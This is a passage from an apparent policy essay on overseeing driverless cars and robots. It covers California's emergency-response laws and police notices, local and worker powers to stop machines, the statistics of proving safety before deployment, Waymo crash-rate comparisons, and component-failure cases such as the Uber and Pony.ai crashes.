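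Some of the burden comes from old rules that don't fit new vehicles well. California's charter carriers must pass a 19-point inspection that covers windscreen wipers and rear-view mirrors. Zoox's purpose-built vehicle has neither, so Zoox had to obtain an exemption. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by one of the utilities commissioners, would make such exemptions unnecessary where the law doesn't require the equipment. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it.

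The DMV removed several requirements from its draft after companies complained about the work involved. Companies no longer have to describe the causes of every hard-braking event or submit an updated safety case within ten business days of a change. They also don't have to say how quickly they would respond to stranded cars or how many people they would have for the job. The department reasoned that these details change often and that it can ask about particular incidents afterwards. This last omission is hard to justify, because staffing is easier to check before an emergency than during one. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

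The department's wide discretion worries companies because officials can close a business under a loosely worded standard and then judge the company's challenge themselves. The rules give companies some protection by listing the grounds for action, setting deadlines for hearings, and requiring the department to approve applications and lift restrictions when companies meet the conditions.

People who want stricter oversight have the opposite worry, that officials will use their discretion to do very little. Suspending a fleet of 100 cars inconveniences few people, but by September 2025 Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California. Its latest expansion drew 29 letters of support, including some from organisations of blind people, cycling coalitions and chambers of commerce. A company that wants to expand applies and gathers supporters, but officials usually have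 to start a reduction themselves. Permission may therefore expand more easily than it shrinks, even though it is supposed to follow the evidence. Officials can reduce this problem by ordering a smaller fleet or shorter hours, which doesn't take the whole service away from passengers.

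## The view that people near the machine should be able to stop it

Even a regulator with all the powers described so far can't use them until it learns that something is wrong. The people beside a robot or driverless car often know first, which is the main reason to let them stop it, whoever approved it. A paramedic can see at once that a stalled robotaxi is blocking an ambulance, while California's DMV may learn of it from a quarterly report. The company should find out sooner than the DMV, unless its remote staff are waiting for a help request that the car never sends.

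Supporters also argue that the power to stop a machine is fair to pedestrians, warehouse workers and patients, who have little say in approving it. This power gives them some control over a risk that others accepted for them.

Both arguments are strongest for the single machine a person can see. A worker who sees a robot arm jerk can tell that it is dangerous, but not whether the cause is a loose bolt or a software fault shared by a thousand other robots. Stopping the other robots requires someone with wider information, so reports from people near the machine also have to reach a company or authority that will act on them.

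### What California's emergency services can do

Emergency services in California got most of their powers over driverless cars from AB 1777, a 2024 law whose emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026. The law's text, in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), requires companies to staff a free emergency telephone line whenever their driverless vehicles are on public roads. Someone who knows what the vehicles are doing must answer within 30 seconds, and the same limit applies to the voice device in each car. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car and either move it as an official directs or let the official move it.

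Moving the car can matter more than stopping it, because a car that blocks a fire engine has usually stopped already. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article for police officers, mentions a Nashville officer who moved a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. The 30-second rule should prevent another 53-minute phone hold like the one during San Francisco's power cut, but it covers only the call, and AB 1777 sets no deadline for moving the car.

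Officials can also clear a whole area. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may send a company a message that identifies a place by address, intersection or coordinates and states how long its vehicles must stay away. They can extend the period if necessary. The law limits these messages to sudden, unexpected events that demand immediate action, so a city probably couldn't use one to keep robotaxis away from a planned parade.

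The company has two minutes to respond, but what it must achieve in that time is less clear. In its announcement, the California DMV said that vehicles inside the area must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations could lead to restrictions or suspension. But the regulation only requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The DMV had changed its draft after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. A company that sends the instruction on time may therefore have complied even if one of its cars stalls beside the fire.

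Companies must also train police and firefighters to use a manual override if the car has one. The DMV may not renew or reinstate a company's permit, or let the company expand its operating domain, unless the company certifies that it meets the telephone line, voice device and override requirements. Heavy driverless trucks need the telephone line and must respond to area messages, but the statute exempts them from the voice device and override rules.

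A second law, SB 1246, deals with getting help to the scene. State senator Dave Cortese, who wrote it, argued that responders need "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail" (quoted by Senator Dave Cortese's office). The bill became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The June version would have required companies to send technicians to incidents within response times set under DMV guidelines. It would also have let city attorneys sue over a car that obstructed an emergency for more than 30 minutes, with penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation. These terms come from *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance for a July hearing, and legislators could still amend them before the final vote.

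### Police notices without a fixed penalty

In September 2025 a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The car had no driver for them to ticket. According to the Miami Herald, a DMV spokesperson said a new "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" would close this gap. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue one to the manufacturer.

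Officers could first do this on July 1, 2026, the date given in both the adopted regulation and California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to companies. The California State Assembly's hearing paper gave the date as January 1, but officers could not have started then because AB 1777 made the notices depend on regulations that the DMV did not adopt until April.

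At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company has 72 hours from receipt to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the notice for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

The DMV therefore relies on the company to report its own violation. The State Assembly's paper objected that police had no duty to send the department a copy, and that it was unclear how they could check that the company had done so. The rules the DMV adopted solve part of this problem. If an officer issues a notice without a traffic stop, perhaps because the car has driven on, the officer must send copies to both the company and the department within 72 hours. After an ordinary stop, only the company has to send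 the notice to the department. A company would be foolish to hide a notice that the police also have on file, but if one got lost, the DMV might not find out.

The other weakness is that a notice carries no set penalty. A human driver pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. A notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The DMV said it would investigate each notice and could restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the company couldn't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026).

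Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which promoted AB 1777, presented the notices mainly as data to help the DMV adjust permits. This is sensible, because an ordinary traffic fine would mean little to Waymo, while ten notices about the same manoeuvre could reveal a software fault. But the DMV doesn't have to act on the notices, however many it receives. It can act forcefully when it chooses, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

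Britain's approach is more conventional. During its pilot services, police and local authorities can send an ordinary penalty charge to a vehicle's registered keeper, and a government portal will let them report it directly to the national regulator.

### Cities and schools that objected

A California city has less direct power over robotaxis than one of its police officers does. Before a service begins, the company must send local authorities a written notice listing the operating conditions, roads, hours, start date and a contact person, but it doesn't need the city's approval.

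In January 2023 San Francisco's County Transportation Authority asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. It described emergency calls about cars that drove erratically or blocked lanes for a few minutes to several hours. The incidents were concentrated downtown, at intersections, on transit and cycling streets, and on the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe or fatal crashes. The authority thought it had heard of only a fraction of the stops, because most reports were of incidents late at night, when few people were around to notice.

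These reports showed where the cars caused trouble, but not how often they did so per mile, and busy streets have more witnesses. In August 2023 the commission nevertheless voted three to one to let both Waymo and Cruise expand their paid services. Trouble with Cruise's cars followed within days, which suggests that the city had noticed a real problem before the state took it seriously. A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have required local authorisation for robotaxi services, but it did not get out of an Assembly committee.

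The school district in Austin, Texas, had better evidence because cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo cars passing while the buses' stop signs were out. By November 20, 2025, the district had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

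Waymo declined to stop and relied on further software changes. It recalled the software in December, but the district kept recording violations. The incident described earlier, in which a car passed a school bus after a remote assistant's mistake, happened in Austin in January 2026.

The school district could do little more than ask Waymo to stop driving during certain hours, because Texas law bars local bodies from regulating automated vehicles. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October 2025 after a similar incident in Atlanta, but it has no quick way to halt a fleet. The district's request was broad, covering about eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo could have offered something narrower, such as avoiding bus routes at those times. The people closest to the danger had video of a repeated fault, but the company still decided whether its cars kept driving.

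### Local consent in Britain

British local authorities can veto a self-driving service, but only when the operator applies for a permit. According to the government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a taxi-like service in England needs consent from the taxi licensing authority in every area where it will operate. Each authority has six weeks to decide. If it refuses and gives written reasons, the application ends, and the law provides no specific right of appeal. If it doesn't respond, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed.

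Bus-like services need similar consent in areas where a public body controls bus services through franchising. The national regulator must also consult police, other emergency services and road authorities, but it does not need their consent.

The guidance suggests that authorities deciding whether to veto a service consider matters such as local transport policy, pick-up points, parking and cars that drive around empty. It leaves national agencies to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, so the veto isn't really a safety check. This division makes sense, since few councils employ anyone who could assess driving software, but it means a council may veto a service because of traffic and has no duty to consider how well the cars drive.

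Once a service is running, only the national regulator can suspend its permit. The regulator must notify the local authority and consider its response, but doesn't need its agreement. The operator needs fresh local consent to add vehicles, so a council that sees a problem after launch can stop the operator from adding vehicles but can't remove any already running.

### Workers who may stop or refuse

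EU law requires most machinery to have an emergency-stop button that works at all times and takes priority over other commands. Pressing it must stop the dangerous movement as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. These rules suit a fixed robot arm, which has an obvious place for the button. A mobile robot may be across the warehouse from the nearest wall-mounted button, and a button on the robot is little use to someone trying to get away from it.

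Under federal rules, American workers may also refuse a dangerous task, but only if they reasonably and in good faith fear death or serious injury, have too little time to get the danger removed through an inspection, and have asked the employer to fix it where possible. The Supreme Court upheld this right in 1980, in a case about two Whirlpool employees who refused to walk on a mesh screen after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Employers may not punish such a refusal, but the federal rules do not require them to pay workers for the time they did not work.

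This right lets a warehouse employee refuse to work beside a faulty humanoid robot, but it gives them no legal power to switch the robot off for everyone else. It also covers only danger to the workers themselves, so a remote assistant who thinks a robotaxi may hit a cyclist can't rely on the right to stop the car against the employer's wishes.

Under Swedish law, employees have elected safety representatives. A representative who finds an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health first asks the employer to act. If that does not help, the representative can order the work to stop until the Swedish Work Environment Authority decides the matter. The representative is not liable for the cost, even if the authority disagrees. A representative could use this power to halt work around a dangerous robot, though it exists to protect employees, not passers-by.

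People with the legal authority to stop a machine may not use it. In 2010 RAD Group, an American consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 workers in several industries and found that they intervened in only about 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they noticed. Workers commonly stayed silent because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it relies on workers' own accounts and the firm sells training in how to intervene.

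Fear of the employer also seems to discourage people from stopping unsafe work. In March 2010, weeks before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, the rig's owner, Transocean, had consultants survey the crew about safety. Everyone on board had the authority to stop unsafe work, but 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey asked about reporting rather than stopping work, but someone afraid to report a hazard is unlikely to halt drilling over it.

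Neither survey was about robots. A robot won't take offence when someone stops it, so the social difficulty of intervening that RAD Group found could be smaller. But the pressure to keep production moving would remain, so the Deepwater Horizon survey supports Ono's call to protect workers who intervene.

### Passengers and patients

A Waymo passenger can press a button to end the trip early. The car then looks for a suitable place to pull over, so the passenger doesn't control exactly where or when it stops. This is reasonable because an instant stop on a fast road could cause a crash. California requires driverless passenger services to let riders speak to remote staff if something goes wrong.

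Support staff may not be able to stop a car immediately. A video that spread widely in January 2025 shows a Waymo passenger in Arizona asking a support agent to stop the car, which kept circling a car park. The agent replied that she could not control it. Waymo said that the detour had lasted about five minutes and that it had since fixed the software. Nobody was hurt, but a passenger who felt ill or frightened would want an agent who could stop the car.

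Patients may be less able than passengers to stop a machine, because some of the people who most need a care robot are frail, confused or unable to reach a button. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) reviewed 93 published systems for monitoring patients or helping with their care. The review checked whether each paper described any governance mechanism, a broad category that includes human oversight, overrides, audit records, safety limits and privacy protection. The table gives the number of systems that had no identifiable mechanism or whose papers gave too little detail to tell.

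| What the system does | Systems | No identifiable or sufficiently described mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Only senses, predicts or passes on data | 4 | 1 |
| Analyses, alerts or recommends, while people act | 67 | 20 |
| Prepares or triggers actions that a person authorises or supervises | 14 | 1 |
| Acts without immediate human confirmation | 8 | 2 |

The largest gap is the 20 of 67 in the second row, but a missing override is less dangerous there because those systems leave the action to people. The two in the last row are more worrying, although eight systems are too few to support a general rate. Ragusa and colleagues treat all these figures as gaps in reporting, not as proof that the systems lacked safeguards. The figures also don't measure how many patients had a way to stop the system, because a paper that described only an audit record would still count as having a mechanism.

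Only 16 of the 93 systems were robots, and none of these had reached sustained use in care. Designers therefore still have time to decide "who can stop the robot", the question Ragusa and colleagues ask. For example, a telepresence robot tested in a real home moved on its own towards a goal that a person had set, and that person could take back control. If a patient can't do this, a nurse or relative would need to be able to, perhaps from another building.

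### False alarms, misuse and a patchwork of local rules

People with a stop button will sometimes press it for no good reason. How much this matters depends on how many machines the button stops. Suppose a hypothetical fleet gives 50,000 rides a day, and passengers make a needless request to stop on one ride in 10,000. The company could easily handle those five requests a day if each stopped one car, but the service would hardly run if each stopped the whole fleet.

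Companies can also send false alarms to emergency services. The June version of SB 1246 would have required companies to alert emergency services whenever an event affected, or could affect, multiple vehicles running on the same system. The Assembly committee warned that dispatchers could receive so many notices about minor faults that they would have less time for real emergencies.

Some people will stop machines on purpose. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which showed that anyone on the street could already stop one without permission. Area messages could be a more tempting target. AB 1777 lets officials send them by any commonly available means of communication, which is convenient for a small fire department but might also help an impostor. The statute does not specify how a company should verify the sender, and the company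 needs to do this reliably within the two minutes it has to respond.

Companies object most strongly to local rules that differ from place to place. Los Angeles County contains 88 cities, and a robotaxi might cross several on one trip. If each city set its own hours and conditions, a lawful trip could become unlawful partway through. Britain has postponed this problem, since its government does not expect pilot services to cross from one licensing area into another. Some in Congress want national standards, which would avoid the problem by overriding state restrictions but would also take away powers that states use to protect people nearby.

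California's area messages offer a better compromise. The state sets one procedure for every company, and local officials decide when to use it. Each message covers a limited place and time, so a mistake does limited harm. But the messages are only for emergencies, and the Austin school district was worried about a fault that kept recurring over several months. Sweden's rule for workplaces could be adapted to such cases. A school district with video evidence could order cars off its bus routes during school runs, and the order would lapse unless the state regulator confirmed it within a few days. The company would lose little business if the district was wrong, and the regulator would have to decide.

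## How much can be shown before deployment

People who want approval in advance and people who would rather correct faults quickly afterwards disagree mainly about how much anyone can learn about a machine before the public encounters it. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare per mile that an approver can learn little about how likely they are, even from a flawless test programme.

### What a clean record is worth

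Suppose a car drives N miles without a crash. If its true crash rate is r per mile, the chance of a clean record is about e^(−rN). To set an upper limit on r with 95% confidence, the approver finds the rate at which a clean record would occur one time in twenty. Setting e^(−rN) to 0.05 gives rN = 2.996, so the limit is about 3/N. If the car crashes once in the same distance, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

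California requires 50,000 miles at each test stage for a robotaxi. If the cars complete them without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on their crash rate is 3/50,000, or 60 crashes per million miles. Completing 500,000 miles without a crash, the distance required for a heavy truck, lowers the limit to 6 per million. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operates. A robotaxi that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could therefore crash up to 15 times as often as a human driver.

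The test is also easy to pass. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have about an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without such a crash, and one that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance. A clean record is even weaker evidence when a test driver is aboard, because the driver may have prevented crashes.

As human driving gets safer, a fleet must drive farther to show that its death rate is no higher. The American rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. To show with 95% confidence that it does not exceed that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the 2024 rate, 250 million miles would have been enough. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according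 to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles.

This argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required at the death rate of the time. This assumes that nobody dies, and any death would raise the number of miles required. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail the test even though it would save lives.

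Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than people if some deaths occurred along the way. If h is the human death rate and a is the fleet's, the distance is roughly

n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, the answer is 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements are very expensive to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

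Less serious events are much easier to test. The table uses the 2025 death rate, the crash rates found by Teoh and colleagues, and an assumed 100 miles of driving per car per day.

| Event | Human rate | Event-free miles needed to match it | Time for 100 cars | Time for 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 per million miles | 740,000 | 74 days | 2.5 days |
| Injury crash | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million | 200 days | 1 week |
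| Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 273 million | 75 years | 2.5 years |

These figures depend on three assumptions that real test programmes break. The first is that the risk is the same on every mile, but a fault that appears only in heavy rain may go unnoticed through a dry summer. The second is that the software doesn't change. If engineers install a new version halfway through a 50,000-mile test, only 25,000 miles are driven with the software that will carry passengers, and the upper limit doubles to 120 crashes per million miles. The third is that the test roads resemble the roads in service. One engineer on a safety mailing list read the RAND figures as requiring only about a million miles for crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers.

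The same arithmetic applies to hours, such as the 400 supervised hours that the ARC proposal asks of a care-home robot.

### Evidence that takes fewer miles

Developers get around the mileage problem by creating dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose, as invented figures, that another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and that the software crashes in 2 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins. Multiplying the two rates gives one such crash every 50 million miles, a figure that road testing could hardly have produced. Engineers can repeat this for every kind of situation and add up the results:

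crash rate = Σ (how often a situation occurs per mile × how often the software crashes in it)

An error in either number makes the answer wrong by the same factor. If sharp cut-ins are four times as common as estimated, so are the crashes they cause. The simulated drivers also have to behave like real ones. If they brake more readily than real drivers when the robotaxi hesitates, the software will look safer than it is. Engineers can check a simulator by staging the same scene on a track and comparing speeds and distances, but they need the simulator most for scenes that are too dangerous to stage.

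A situation missing from the list of scenarios adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. So when a developer reports that its software passed every scenario, that result depends on who wrote the list. Waymo's cars have driven into a flooded road and past a stopped school bus, and a list based on ordinary traffic could easily omit both. Failures in how two components interact are also easy to omit, because each supplier tends to test its own part.

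Replaying real crashes solves part of this problem, since nobody has to invent the scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Much of the first result is to be expected, because software that doesn't speed or drink will avoid many crashes caused by drivers who do. The sample also contains only human mistakes, so it can't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

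An outside tester can make the exercise more demanding. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the researchers hadn't known about.

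Those results don't apply to commercial robotaxis, but they do show that testing in advance is good at identifying bad systems. A system that crashes every 330 miles would crash about 150 times in a 50,000-mile test, so an approver needs very little driving to reject it. Proving that a system is good takes far longer. Track tests have another weakness, because a maker who knows the exercises can tune the software to pass them.

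Developers can also learn more from each mile by counting near misses, which happen much more often than crashes, but it is hard to tell which near misses would have led to injuries. Even actual contact is a poor guide to serious harm. Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. If a developer counted every bump as a warning of serious harm, trivial contacts in slow traffic would dominate its figures.

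A near-miss measure based on human driving may also emphasize the wrong situations. In Waymo's data, rear-end collisions make up about 48% of its injury crashes, against 17% for human drivers. Waymo still has fewer of them per mile than human drivers do, but they make up a larger share because it has reduced other kinds of crash, especially at intersections, even more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types, also distinguishes a type's rate from its share. A measure built to predict human intersection crashes could therefore miss many of the crashes that robotaxis still have.

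A safety case review considers the evidence from all these methods together. A good reviewer can notice that the simulator has never been checked in fog, or that the argument relies on test drivers who won't be in the car after deployment. But a reviewer can't supply the missing evidence, and may overlook the same hazards as the maker. Kalra and Paddock recommended developing simulation, scenario tests and other alternatives to test driving, but warned that some uncertainty would remain even if all of them were used.

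### What the record shows after deployment

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and people. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

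| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they leave out any error in it. The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 human drivers would have had. The Waymo count may rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

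Waymo's cars are newer than the average human-driven car, but this seems to explain little of the difference in injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and compared the robotaxis with both recent human-driven models and the whole population of human-driven cars. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the recent models and 92% fewer than the whole population.

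The other objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, and they accept that this lowers the injury rate. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

### An outside check

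Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the answer, so the most useful check is a study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The study covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, while people often don't report real crashes, so the raw numbers weren't comparable. Three researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases against the automated cars.

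In the study, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

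The check is not fully independent. The mileage comes from Waymo, the crash accounts come from the companies, and two of the researchers had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for studies of this kind. But it uses a different method and benchmark, and the benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27.

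Much of that gap probably comes from Waymo's adjustments for unreported crashes and for driving in the busiest districts, and from the outside study's use of a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's estimate of a 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on which human driving is used for comparison. Even so, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is about half the lower of the two human rates. It seems safe to conclude that these cars have fewer injury crashes than people on the streets where they operate, though the exact percentage is less certain.

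### What the crash rates leave open

Deaths are still too rare to establish firmly whether self-driving cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it considers even its present mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

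The comparisons also don't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Evidence from city streets can't show how safe the cars are on freeways or in snow. Waymo's record on ordinary streets was excellent when California barred it from freeways. Crashes at freeway speed are more severe, and stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a freeway.

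Waymo's record also doesn't show whether other companies' cars are safe. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that were serious enough to count, but they couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise hadn't published the necessary mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The article also calls for better federal monitoring. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, and to distinguish remote driving from remote advice.

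A good average can also hide a particular fault. In Austin, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 84% below the human benchmark, yet its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The crash rate would not have shown this fault unless a car had hit a child.

New software is even harder to judge from crash counts, because Waymo's figures pool many releases. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet might average four in its first 3 million miles with it, compared with about two for the old software. But the old software would have four or more in that distance about one time in seven by chance, so four crashes wouldn't prove that anything had changed. People who rely on correcting faults quickly therefore have to investigate individual incidents, such as those recorded by the school buses' cameras, instead of waiting for the statistics.

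### What an approver can know on the first day

Before a new company carries its first passenger, an approver can know that the system isn't terrible. Tests can show that it handles the situations on a list, and a review can show whether the company's reasoning is coherent. If the company has a long record elsewhere, the approver can use it as evidence to the extent that the streets, weather and software are similar. A city considering Waymo today has far better evidence than Phoenix had in 2020, or than the city would have about a newcomer.

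An approver can't learn the death rate of a new company's vehicles from any feasible test programme, because only a large fleet in service can drive enough miles to measure it. An authority that insisted on knowing the rate first would have to refuse every new company indefinitely. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot services and rules with scheduled reviews, so that regulators could revise the requirements as they learned more. This favours permission in stages over a single approval, although approval in advance is still useful for keeping out bad systems.

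Regulators could also require more testing. The 50,000 test miles California requires are too few to show that a robotaxi crashes no more often than a person, but 740,000 miles without a police-reported crash could show it, and 100 cars could drive them in under three months. A company that had a crash would need more miles. The extra testing would cost money and could injure people. Over 740,000 miles, a fleet no better than human drivers would have about one injury crash, and a fleet five times worse would have five or six, unless test drivers prevented some of them. The regulator has to decide at the start how many miles to allow before it reviews the evidence again, without knowing which of these fleets it has approved.

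## Whether approved parts make an approved whole, and what a change reopens

Nobody can test a new robotaxi for long enough to measure its rarest failures, so engineers would like to test the parts separately and use the results to calculate how often the whole vehicle will fail. A supplier can put a braking computer through far more demands on a test bench than a fleet will meet on the road. But the calculation is right only if the parts fail for unrelated reasons and behave in the vehicle as they did on the bench.

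### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a car has two systems for detecting pedestrians ahead and brakes if either one reports somebody. Each system misses a pedestrian one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as thick spray or a fault in a shared power supply. With p for one system's failure rate and β for the shared fraction, a standard model gives

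P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Shared causes make both systems fail once in a million demands, and coincidence adds only about one failure in 100 million. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if the two systems failed independently. A third system of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

Testing can't easily show how independent the systems are. An engineer needs 30,000 failure-free demands to show, with 95% confidence, that one system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that the pair fails no more than once in 100 million would take 300 million. Engineers usually have to argue for independence in the safety case instead, for instance by pointing to different sensors, power supplies and suppliers.

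Using different suppliers gives less protection than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two companies' neural networks could similarly share a weakness if, for example, both companies trained them on pictures with few people in wheelchairs.

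### Mismatched assumptions, timing and handover

Parts can also work as their suppliers described and still fail together. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of video frames, and the company that writes the tracking software assumes that these misses occur at random. If they did, the detector would almost never miss the same person ten frames in a row. But someone carrying a large sheet of plasterboard may look odd in every frame, so the detector may keep missing them. The car could then drive at that person even though both suppliers' test reports were accurate.

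A part that worked in one vehicle can fail in a new one if it depends on a forgotten assumption about the old one. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so one number grew too large for the software to store, and the navigation computer shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight.

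Delays add up across parts as well. If a new detector is more accurate but takes a tenth of a second longer, a car at 40 miles per hour travels another 1.8 metres before it begins to brake. The detector's supplier can truthfully report an improvement, and only someone who measures the whole chain from camera to brakes will notice the added delay.

The handover to a person is often the hardest connection to test. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its driving system was in control so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. To avoid false alarms, Uber's software held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency and relied on the test driver to respond. Uber had a reason for each choice,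 but together they left the car depending on a driver who was looking at a phone. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for federal investigators, and its own braking system avoided the collision in 17.

### The Pony.ai crash

A much less serious crash shows how a safety check can cause a failure. On October 28, 2021, a driverless test car belonging to the robotaxi developer Pony.ai turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a street sign on the median. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), which Pony.ai filed with NHTSA, describes the sequence of events.

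Computers store many decimal numbers only approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ by a tiny rounding error. One of the car's diagnostic checks wrongly treated such a difference as a mismatch in the location data and shut down the driving system while the car was moving. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign. Nobody was injured.

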